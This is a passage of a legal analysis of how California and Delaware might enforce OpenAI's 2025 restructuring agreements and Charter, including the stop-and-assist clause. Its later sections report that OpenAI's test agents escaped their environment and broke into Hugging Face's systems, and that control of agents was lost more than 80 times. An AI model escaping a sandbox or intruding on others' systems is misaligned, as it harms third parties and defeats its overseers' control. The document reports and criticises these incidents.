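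The state could also try to hold the PBC directly responsible. A new company can become bound by an earlier agreement if it knowingly accepts the benefits, and the PBC benefited from California's decision not to sue. The state could argue that the business knew the terms because Renny Hwang, who signed the agreement, was a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's for-profit companies. But Hwang signed only on behalf of the nonprofit, and a court might find that the agreement binds only the nonprofit.

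For several other conditions, the drafters avoided this problem by requiring a document that binds the PBC itself, but they did not require one for the Charter.

| Term in the California memorandum | What binds the PBC itself | Nonprofit's consent to a change | Notice to California of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | Its certificate | Required | 21 days |
| Considering only the mission on safety and security | Its certificate | Required | Not listed separately |
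| The Safety and Security Committee's approval right | A contract with the nonprofit | Required, as a party to the contract | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Headquarters in California | No document named | Implied | 21 days |
| The OpenAI Charter | No document named | Not mentioned | None |

OpenAI must warn the state three weeks before it moves its headquarters out of California, but it doesn't have to warn the state before it deletes the stop-and-assist clause from the Charter. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general bill the nonprofit for experts only when they study an event on the notice list, so it doesn't cover experts who study a proposed change to the Charter.

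The Charter's absence from the list in paragraph 19 does not let OpenAI change it freely, though OpenAI might argue that it does. That paragraph covers decisions that the nonprofit may take once it has told the state, and leaving something off the list does not cancel the separate promise in paragraph 4. The attorney general could argue that the Charter is missing because the parties did not expect anyone to change it. The omission matters more in practice, because the state would have to notice an edit for itself and object after OpenAI had already told its staff and investors about the new version. The Charter is a public page, so an edit would be easy to detect, but the committee's contract with the PBC is not public.

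### Why the certificate matters

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the PBC's certificate, but that it had not been included. OpenAI had not offered to include it. Before the restructuring closed, OpenAI told the public that its "PBC charter and governance" would make the mission the guide for safety decisions. By "PBC charter" it meant the certificate. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the certificate between the restructuring and September 2026.

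The PBC's directors must weigh profit against the public benefit named in the certificate, which is the mission alone. Adding the Charter to the certificate would have changed that duty. Directors may still vote according to the Charter if they think it is a good guide to the mission, even if that costs shareholders money, but they have no separate duty to give the Charter weight.

The omission also limits what shareholders can do. In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people who together owned 2% of the PBC could sue its board for not following the Charter or the mission. Whitmer answered that they "would at least have standing to bring that case". Standing would let them sue, but it does not mean they would win. He thought such a case more promising if it concerned safety, because the certificate makes the mission the only consideration on safety questions. A complaint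 based on the Charter alone could not rely on any clause in the certificate.

A certificate is also harder to change. Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to define safe AGI in the PBC's certificate, arguing that commitments in a filed document are "public and durable". The Charter has always been public, but how long it lasts depends on the memorandum.

The 2025 agreements gave California a written promise about the Charter that the state can go to court to enforce. In one respect, though, the Charter lost legal weight. The old operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain had cited to the attorneys general, put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. The certificate that replaced it omits those principles, and the memorandum does not rank them above profit.

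### What California could do

Paragraph 24 sends disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both parties accepted that court's authority, so the state would not have to argue about which state's courts should hear the case. Musk and OpenAI had a similar argument, over which state's law applied. The state would have four years from a breach to sue, the usual period in California for written contracts.

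A contract claim would also let the state avoid some difficult arguments, because it could argue that OpenAI broke a specific term of the memorandum. Without the memorandum, the attorney general would have to show that the nonprofit's directors had betrayed its purpose, and the business judgment rule would protect many of their decisions.

Paragraph 27 requires both parties' written consent to end the memorandum, so OpenAI can't withdraw on its own. But a future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum or to drop paragraph 4, and nothing in it requires public notice or a hearing first.

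The attorney general's promise not to object to the restructuring is conditional. He made it in paragraph 22 on the basis of what OpenAI had told him, provided that OpenAI had not left out any material fact. In paragraph 28 he relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations, and reserved all his rights. He probably can't object now just because he has changed his mind, since that would make his promise meaningless. But if he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

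OpenAI might reply that a false statement about the Charter would not have been material, since it vouched for its representations only "in all material respects". The California Department of Justice published Bonta's list of the concessions he had won, and the list did not name the Charter, which gives this argument some support. Someone in the Delaware attorney general's office did call the Charter a key concession, but that shows only what mattered to Delaware.

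#### Realistic remedies

The memorandum sets no fines, and damages would be hard to calculate because the state loses no money if OpenAI ignores the Charter. The natural remedy is specific performance, a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised.

An order to put the 2018 text back on the website would be the easiest to get, because a judge could describe exactly what OpenAI had to do. OpenAI would still have a technical objection, because section 3390 of California's Civil Code bars specific performance of an agreement to procure the act of a third person, and OpenAI could say that the nonprofit had promised an act by the PBC. The state would answer that a subsidiary whose directors the nonprofit appoints is hardly a third person. It could also ask for an order against the nonprofit alone, requiring it to use its existing powers.

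The same section rules out specific performance if a term is too uncertain for a court to say what the party must do. That would be a serious obstacle to an order requiring the PBC to "use" the Charter's principles. A judge might declare that the PBC has a duty to use them, or order it to document how it considered them in a major decision, but would be very unlikely to supervise whether OpenAI had done enough to avoid concentrating power.

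Undoing the restructuring is the most drastic possibility and the least likely. Whitmer said in November 2025 that the attorneys general could still stop the deal if OpenAI broke its obligations. New investors have bought in since then. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. A court would hesitate to disrupt those investments over the Charter, a document published on a website, although it might consider doing so if OpenAI had deceived the state about something central.

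The state could also use the published Charter against the PBC under California's unfair competition law, which applies to the PBC even though it never signed the memorandum. The law forbids businesses from making misleading statements, and the attorney general can sue without finding a customer who was misled. Penalties run up to $2,500 per violation. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could fall under this law and a related one on false advertising. If the PBC publishes the Charter as the principles it uses but doesn't use them, the state could argue that the page misstates how the company operates. OpenAI would answer that most of the Charter is aspiration rather than fact, and it would be right about phrases like "we'll strive to lead."

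California has already used its unfair competition law against OpenAI in a different matter, a cyberattack by OpenAI's models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in San Francisco, names the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants and cites that law and the state's public nuisance statute on its title page.

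In most disputes over the Charter, a lawsuit would be a last resort. The memorandum gives the attorney general's office regular meetings with OpenAI, and the office can put the Charter on the agenda. Whitmer thought the number of meetings was a minimum and that OpenAI would find it hard to refuse more. Because OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public, it has good reason to restore a removed page before the state sues over it.

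### How Delaware's document differs

Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, in which Jennings set out the conditions on which she would not oppose the restructuring. Whitmer contrasted it with California's document, which was "signed by both parties". The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls the result a "settlement" in its title and an "agreement" in its text, but the governor's office did not negotiate it, and its wording does not determine what the document is.

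Delaware's legal options depend on whether a commitment is a promise or a condition. Delaware could sue OpenAI just for breaking a promise. If OpenAI failed to meet a condition, Jennings could object again, but she might still need to prove a breach of charity law to win in court. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both states made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

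Delaware has a reasonable argument that OpenAI made promises too. Jennings's office described the terms as "commitments" that she had "secured" after a long negotiation, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on the day she issued the statement. A court could infer an agreement from that conduct. It could also apply promissory estoppel, reasoning that Delaware gave up its chance to sue before closing in reliance on OpenAI's promises. Whitmer assumed that Delaware could sue for a breach of its statement, "or however it's phrased".

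Jennings has a weaker document than Bonta's signed agreement, but her position on the underlying law is stronger. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and she can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose whether or not the statement is a contract. If they let the PBC abandon the Charter after telling two states that the PBC would use it, she could present that as evidence of neglect.

### Why outsiders probably can't enforce the terms

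Donors, employees, customers and advocacy groups are not parties to either document. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that to sue under someone else's contract, an outsider must show that they would benefit from it, that a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and that letting them sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

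A member of the public might meet the requirements about benefit, since the nonprofit exists for all of humanity and the attorney general signed "on behalf of the People". The requirement about the parties' expectations is much harder to meet. The parties gave the attorney general the meetings, the advance notice and the right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. They also named one court for disputes between themselves. Nothing suggests they expected outsiders to sue, and California has long restricted who may sue charities.

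A rival AI developer would face the same difficulty, even though the stop-and-assist clause describes help OpenAI would give such a developer. The memorandum names no rival and does not repeat the clause.

### Is the Charter "binding"?

People who followed the negotiations closely have described the result in ways that seem to conflict. In its introduction to Whitmer's interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, "remains binding". In the November 2025 assessment that Whitmer helped write, Not For Private Gain stated that the clause was not in the PBC's certificate, where it would have to be "to legally bind the PBC".

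Whitmer's words in the interview are more cautious than the introduction. He said the Charter's principles were "much more enshrined than they were before", but that OpenAI could have incorporated them more effectively. He was pleased that the attorneys general mentioned the Charter at all. He said that if the Charter did not guide the company, it would at least guide their oversight, which he called "the next best thing". Wiblin was also less definite in conversation, saying that the stop-and-assist clause was still there "nominally" and that OpenAI would be "kind of required" to act on it.

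Calling the Charter "binding" is defensible if it means that OpenAI has made a promise about the Charter to someone who can sue over it. But the word could mislead readers into thinking that a court would order the PBC to carry out each commitment in the Charter. Saying that the Charter "remains" binding is also doubtful, because before 2025 it had legal force mainly through an operating agreement that OpenAI has since replaced.

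Not For Private Gain is right that the certificate omits the clause, but it overstates what would be needed to bind the PBC, because a company can also bind itself by contract. The PBC could sign an agreement with the nonprofit to follow the Charter, like the one the states required for the Safety and Security Committee, and the nonprofit could then enforce it. This might be easier than amending the certificate, which would need a shareholder vote. But the agreement would be less effective in practice, because nearly all the people who would have to enforce it for the nonprofit also sit on the PBC's board.

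Two days after the restructuring, the Financial Times quoted an unnamed attorney in Delaware Attorney General Jennings's office, who said that the Charter "was important to us" and called it "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain reproduces the remark. It helps the state argue that the term means more than keeping a page online, which would be a very small concession. But OpenAI's December 2024 plan had not mentioned the Charter, and the coalition had feared that the new company would drop it. Getting the PBC to take over the Charter could therefore have counted as a concession even if nobody discussed how closely the PBC had to follow it. An anonymous comment to a newspaper would also carry little weight in court.

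The coalition's other reason for valuing the term is more persuasive than the idea that the clause now binds the PBC. It worried that OpenAI was changing what its mission meant. In a March 2025 policy submission, OpenAI had explained the mission by saying that it was building AI "to help people solve hard problems", which could describe almost any AI company. Under the Charter's more demanding account, OpenAI aims for AGI to go well even if another developer builds it. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI could no longer equate the mission with its own success once the nonprofit had confirmed to two states that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission.

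Before October 2025, OpenAI could have dismissed the Charter as a 2018 strategy paper it had outgrown. If an attorney general now cited the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires, OpenAI could not make that argument without explaining why it had told a regulator the opposite. This matters most for safety decisions, in which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission.

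## Have the states held OpenAI to the agreements?

As far as the public record shows, the states have not gone to court to enforce the agreements. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, but it sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law, not the agreements. OpenAI has kept the Charter online and added the independent director that the states required. Outsiders can't check whether it has complied with many of the other terms, because the relevant contracts, meetings and committee decisions are private.

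### A second set of principles

On 26 April 2026, the day before Musk's trial opened, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It lists five principles that "guide our work": democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It restates the mission but omits the stop-and-assist promise and does not mention the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
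|---|---|---|
| A safe rival close to AGI | OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it | OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" |
| Concentrated power | OpenAI commits to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI "will resist" the technology's potential to consolidate power |
| Duty to humanity | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Not mentioned |
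| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will act to minimise them | Not mentioned |
| Success by another developer | Fulfils the mission if OpenAI's work helped | Not mentioned |
| Changes to the text | No procedure | OpenAI expects to update its positions and promises to be open about when, how and why |

The difference on rivals matters most in law. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to do something if a described event happened, so a court could at least ask whether it had happened. Altman made a prediction and left OpenAI to judge when collaboration was needed. His version is broader in one respect, because he wrote that OpenAI might have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which could mean slowing down even if no rival was ahead.

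Altman also chose softer verbs. He used the word "committed" once, about "doing our part to make the future better than the past", which no court could enforce.

OpenAI has not said on either page that the new principles replace the Charter. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Charter was still posted and contained the stop-and-assist clause. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's "operating principles", which also makes it hard for OpenAI to claim it dropped the Charter in April without telling anyone.

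OpenAI seems to rely more on the newer text. In a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's post. An attorney general could cite this as evidence that the PBC uses something other than the Charter to carry out its mission, contrary to what the nonprofit told both states. OpenAI could answer that a company can have two sets of principles, and that the April set deals mostly with products and public policy. That is probably good enough while the two sets don't conflict. But if a rival came close to building AGI, the directors might have to choose between assisting it and pursuing Altman's goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and of the two sets, only the Charter appears in the agreements with the states.

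Not For Private Gain's September review covers those agreements term by term and records no objection from either attorney general to the April principles. Either may have raised the subject with OpenAI privately, since nothing about their regular meetings is public.

### The terms that outsiders can check

The same review rates OpenAI on 20 commitments. It finds OpenAI compliant on five, including publication of the Charter, and "presumed compliant" on eight more, where there is no sign of a breach but little evidence either way. It rates three as "potentially noncompliant" and one, on protecting teenagers, as partly met. For the remaining three, the deadline had not passed or there was too little information. The reviewers, who are critics of the restructuring, found no clear breach.

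#### A director who serves only the nonprofit

By 28 October 2026 the nonprofit needed two directors who did not also sit on the PBC's board, and it had only one, Zico Kolter. In July it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, but it put them on the PBC's board too, so neither met the requirement. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both financial companies that are large OpenAI customers.

The nonprofit met the requirement on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The date comes from *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website that grades OpenAI's first year under the California memorandum. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity, because it came soon after the break-in. The timing looks convenient, but OpenAI chose a newcomer with expertise in safety, as Not For Private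 Gain had hoped.

The memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director" serve only the nonprofit. Christiano would not qualify if "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, but a court would be very unlikely to read it that way, because the requirement exists to make the nonprofit's board more independent and his appointment does that.

The improvement is small. The nonprofit's board has grown from eight directors to eleven, and the number who also sit on the PBC's board has risen from seven to nine. Kolter and Christiano, the two who don't, can question the others but can't outvote them, so the nonprofit still can't use its power to remove PBC directors unless some of those directors agree.

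#### The annual report

The PBC must publish a report "at least annually" that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. It had published none by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements, but none was yet due. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but the natural reading is that it was due within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026.

The easiest breach for California to prove would be a missing report, because a judge would only have to check whether the document existed. California would find it much harder to challenge a report with little detail, because the memorandum lets OpenAI decide what to include.

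The Not For Private Gain coalition suggested eight topics for the first report, including the stop-and-assist clause. It asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe how it had prepared to use it. The coalition wrote that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded that obligation. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to answer the coalition, but the attorney general's office can ask the same question in private.

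#### The Safety and Security Committee

Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that one of the nonprofit's main remaining powers works in practice, although OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why.

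Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works full time on overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and had no chief executive in September. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit doesn't do technical work. Still, the description is strange, because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the PBC on safety.

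The memorandum that the California Attorney General negotiated does not require the committee to have staff. It requires the PBC to supply whatever people and resources the nonprofit "reasonably requires", so if the nonprofit never asks for any, the PBC has not broken its promise. The attorney general would then have to argue that the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties by not asking, which is harder because directors have a lot of discretion over how they organise their work.

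The July break-in is also relevant to the rule that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that rule. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a test in late June, advised that stopping it "was not required", and resumed similar tests in early July after the agents crashed a server.

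Those decisions look bad in hindsight, but they don't establish a breach. The rule governs what directors consider, and no public evidence shows that any director knew about the warning signs or weighed revenue against them. If none knew, the problem was that the information never reached the board or the committee. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. The attorney general can find out more than the public because the memorandum entitles him to a copy of the committee's contract with the PBC and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations.

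### How reliable is the critics' report card?

*OpenAI Report Card* is useful as a list of complaints, but some of its claims go further than the documents behind them.

The website states that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to "properly staff and resource" the Safety and Security Committee. No paragraph of the memorandum does so. The closest one puts the duty on the PBC and makes it depend on what the nonprofit needs. The website also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI changed the wording on a tax form, but the mission in the certificate of incorporation stayed the same.

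According to its summary, OpenAI has also dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. In the fuller account on the same page, those closures span about two years and include the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's priorities, but not a record of its conduct under the memorandum.

The website makes a stronger case about conflicts of interest, which OpenAI promised in the Charter to minimise. Drawing on documents from Musk's case, it describes a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, and reports that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Holding shares doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it would matter whether the three disclosed their interests and stayed out of the decision. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict of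 interest policies, and OpenAI has not published the details of its policy.

OpenAI has answered its safety critics mainly by announcing new measures. It wrote to California's governor asking for stronger safety rules, including independent audits, according to the report card. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on its premises to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors could do some of the work the committee has no staff to do. But OpenAI set up the arrangement voluntarily, and the states' agreements do not require it to continue.

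### California's lawsuit

California sued on the day OpenAI announced those assessments. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and so misled and endangered the public.

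The California Attorney General's complaint makes two kinds of claim against the nonprofit and the PBC. The first, under the state's unfair competition law, is that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The second, under public nuisance law, is that the testing itself endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. A public nuisance is a condition, such as pollution, that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or property. The state can ask a court to make whoever caused it clean it up.

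Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

He wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

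OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other labs has some force against the nuisance claim, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outside systems, but less against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

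#### What the suit has to do with the 2025 agreements

The complaint looks like a consumer protection case that Bonta could have brought against any AI company. Its opening pages don't mention the Charter, the memorandum or OpenAI's charitable purpose. The title page lists no claim for breach of contract or charitable trust, and the lawyers named there don't include Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state.

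Bonta had practical reasons to use the unfair competition law. Unlike the memorandum, it carries fines and applies to the PBC directly. It also doesn't require him to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

His allegations still overlap with the agreements. If OpenAI withheld information about safety incidents, it may have broken its promise to keep his office informed. The complaint also describes an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Evidence that the directors shared that attitude would support a claim that they broke the mission-only rule.

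The lawsuit doesn't prevent Bonta from making those claims later, because both parties to the memorandum reserved their rights in any other litigation. Documents he obtains in this case could show whether OpenAI told its Safety and Security Committee about the earlier incidents, something outsiders can't find out.

### Delaware and the other states

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, warned in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to a Financial Times report quoted by Not For Private Gain. The coalition's September 2026 review reports no enforcement of the agreements by her office or Bonta's. Because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, Jennings would be the obvious official to sue its directors if they failed to oversee the testing that led to the July break-in.

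States that have no agreement with OpenAI have been more active in public. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general announced a suit accusing the company and Altman of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Later that month, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that New York had served a subpoena as part of an investigation by 42 attorneys general. The subpoena demanded records on subjects including advertising, the treatment of children and OpenAI's internal policies. By mid-November, according to Boone, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot.

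The July break-in brought another group of states together. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. The letter demands, among other things, that OpenAI protect employees who report harmful conduct and that it stop the tests until it can show they are safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office then issued a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

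Only California and Delaware can enforce the 2025 agreements, but every state and the federal government have laws against deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to the report card. More officials could therefore invoke the Charter under deception law than by any other route.

### How deception law can reach a published promise

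California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" has a looser meaning here than in Musk's fraud claim, because the state has to show only that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that a particular person believed the statement, or that anyone lost money. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court applied this standard and upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

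An accurate statement can still mislead. For example, a company may deceive people if it advertises its safety tests but doesn't mention that it switched off the monitoring. A court considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the whole message, including what it omits.

This route avoids the question of whether the Charter binds OpenAI. The state would argue that OpenAI told the public it was following the Charter when it wasn't. OpenAI had no right to mislead people about this, even if it was free to abandon the Charter in 2019.

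#### Why vague promises are hard to sue on

Courts do not treat every boast as a factual claim. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar Satellite Corp.* (2003), a satellite television company advertised "crystal clear" pictures, 50 channels and a programme guide covering the next seven days. The court held that "crystal clear" was too vague to be deceptive, because it did not commit the company to any measurable standard. The number of channels and the length of the guide were facts a court could check.

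Most of the Charter is closer to "crystal clear". A judge can't measure whether OpenAI acts for "the benefit of all" or "will actively cooperate" with other institutions. Four passages are more specific:

- **"The principles we use"**. OpenAI introduces the Charter as a description of how it operates now. If board records showed that nobody had consulted it for years, the description would be misleading.
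- **The fiduciary duty to humanity**. The PBC now publishes this sentence, but its directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. A reader could easily come away with the wrong idea of whom they serve.
- **Publishing research**. The Charter still states that "today" OpenAI's public goods include "publishing most of our AI research". OpenAI has kept the designs of its main models secret since GPT-4, so this looks out of date, and the page carries no date to warn readers.
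- **The stop-and-assist clause**. As in Musk's fraud claim, this would turn on intention, so the state would need evidence such as a decision by executives never to use the clause.

The sentence about fiduciary duty is the most interesting because it concerns directors' legal duties and a court could compare it with the PBC's certificate. OpenAI would reply that "our" refers to the whole organisation, including the nonprofit, and that few readers take a mission statement as legal advice. Suing the PBC for publishing that sentence would also be awkward for California, which had required its publication.

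OpenAI could also argue that the US Constitution protects the Charter as free speech. States have more room to regulate commercial speech than statements on public issues. In *Kasky v. Nike*, the California Supreme Court treated Nike's statements about its factories as commercial because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. A court could classify the Charter either way. OpenAI was a charity with no product to sell when it wrote the Charter, and much of it is about how society should handle AGI. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars publishes it now, and customers and recruits can read it.

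Since California's voters narrowed the unfair competition law in 2004, private claimants, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In September 2026, a public interest law nonprofit filed its own suit over the July break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Any claim it made under this law would have to meet that test.

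#### What winning would achieve

A deception case tests whether a company's statements match its conduct, so the company can usually fix a mismatch by changing the statements. If the Charter misled people, OpenAI could take it down or label it a historical document. A court might impose fines for past deception, but under deception law alone it would have little reason to make OpenAI follow the Charter's principles.

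The memorandum limits that option. Removing the page could breach the agreement, and leaving it up without following it could lead to a claim that OpenAI is misleading the public. Both claims are fairly weak, but a lawyer advising OpenAI would have to consider them.

California's pending case involves statements more specific than those in the Charter. Engineers can determine from records whether OpenAI monitored its tests. A win for Bonta on that point would show that OpenAI's safety assurances can have legal consequences, but it wouldn't settle whether a broad statement of principles can too.

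SB 53, California's law on AI developers, allows a more targeted version of the same claim. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The title page of Bonta's complaint does not cite SB 53. The law applies more readily to OpenAI's safety frameworks than to the Charter, because few sentences in the Charter concern how OpenAI manages a particular risk.

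### What OpenAI tells investors

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, as Stan reported. US rules let a company submit a draft filing privately to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The company must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

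The published version will matter because securities law is stricter than consumer law in some ways. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to mislead them. The federal law that protects many predictions by listed companies doesn't apply to initial public offerings. Investors would still find it hard to sue over vague optimism, so much would depend on how precisely OpenAI describes its obligations.

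OpenAI will have to decide how to describe the Charter to investors. A company must disclose the main risks of buying its shares, and a promise to stop competing when a rival pulls ahead looks like one of them. If OpenAI lists the clause as a risk, it will be telling investors that it might keep the promise, and an attorney general could quote the passage back to the company. If it omits the clause or calls the Charter aspirational, Bonta and Jennings could ask how that fits with what the nonprofit told them in October 2025.

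## Could a court make OpenAI stop competing and assist a rival?

A court almost certainly could not make OpenAI stop competing and assist a rival. The stop-and-assist clause is the most specific promise in the Charter, but OpenAI didn't specify nearly everything a judge would need to know to enforce it. A deal between two leading AI companies to stop competing could also be illegal. An attorney general would have a better chance of making OpenAI's directors consider the clause and explain their decision.

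### The clause and a hypothetical case

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI "before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and set no fixed trigger, saying only that a typical one "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

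In a hypothetical case, a rival lab announces in March 2027 that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Independent forecasters examine its evidence and agree. The lab has a published safety policy and lets outsiders test its models. OpenAI keeps training larger models and offers no help, its directors never discuss the clause, and someone sues.

### What the court would have to decide

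#### What counts as AGI

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so a judge would have to decide how to measure work. Suppose the rival's system could beat people at nearly all computer-based work but not at nursing or plumbing. If computer-based work made up 45% of working hours and 60% of wages (both figures are invented), the system would be AGI by wages but not by hours. The judge would also have to decide whether the system must be cheaper than a person, and how much supervision it can need and still be "highly autonomous".

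The judge would apply this definition to a system nobody had built yet. Each side would bring experts, who would probably disagree. Even Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer, who want stronger controls on OpenAI, wrote in Tech Policy Press that experts differ on what AGI means and whether anyone will ever achieve it.

OpenAI has already had trouble with one contract term that depended on AGI, its board's right to cut off Microsoft's access. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the term in 2019, but that it later became a point of conflict. Willison (2026), who tracked the term's wording over the years, wrote in April 2026 that it appeared to have ended. Unlike that term, the stop-and-assist clause doesn't name anyone to decide when it applies.

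#### Whether the rival is close enough

OpenAI's example doesn't specify whose estimate of the chances counts. The rival's own forecast would be poor evidence, because labs raising money already have a reason to exaggerate, and they would have a stronger one if an optimistic forecast could force a competitor to withdraw. OpenAI's internal forecasts of its rivals' progress would be more convincing.

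A rival could also be close to building AGI without being likely to build it first. Suppose OpenAI and the rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, independently of each other. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, or 1 − (0.4 × 0.4). Since they are evenly matched, each has a 42% chance of getting there first. The rival would meet the two-year example but would probably not build AGI "before we do". A court would have to decide which test mattered, and OpenAI would have the better argument because the words "before we do" are in the promise itself.

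OpenAI would also say that it was ahead. In April 2026 it told investors that it had more computing power than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). In September it said its GPT-6 Astra model had overtaken Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, it could argue that the clause no longer applied.

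#### Who judges the rival's values

The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so in practice OpenAI would decide. California courts can still review a promise that depends on one side's approval. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on the condition that he was satisfied with the leases he could get. The California Supreme Court held that he had to judge the leases in good faith. By that standard, OpenAI could refuse to help a rival it honestly distrusted but could not invent a concern to protect its revenue.

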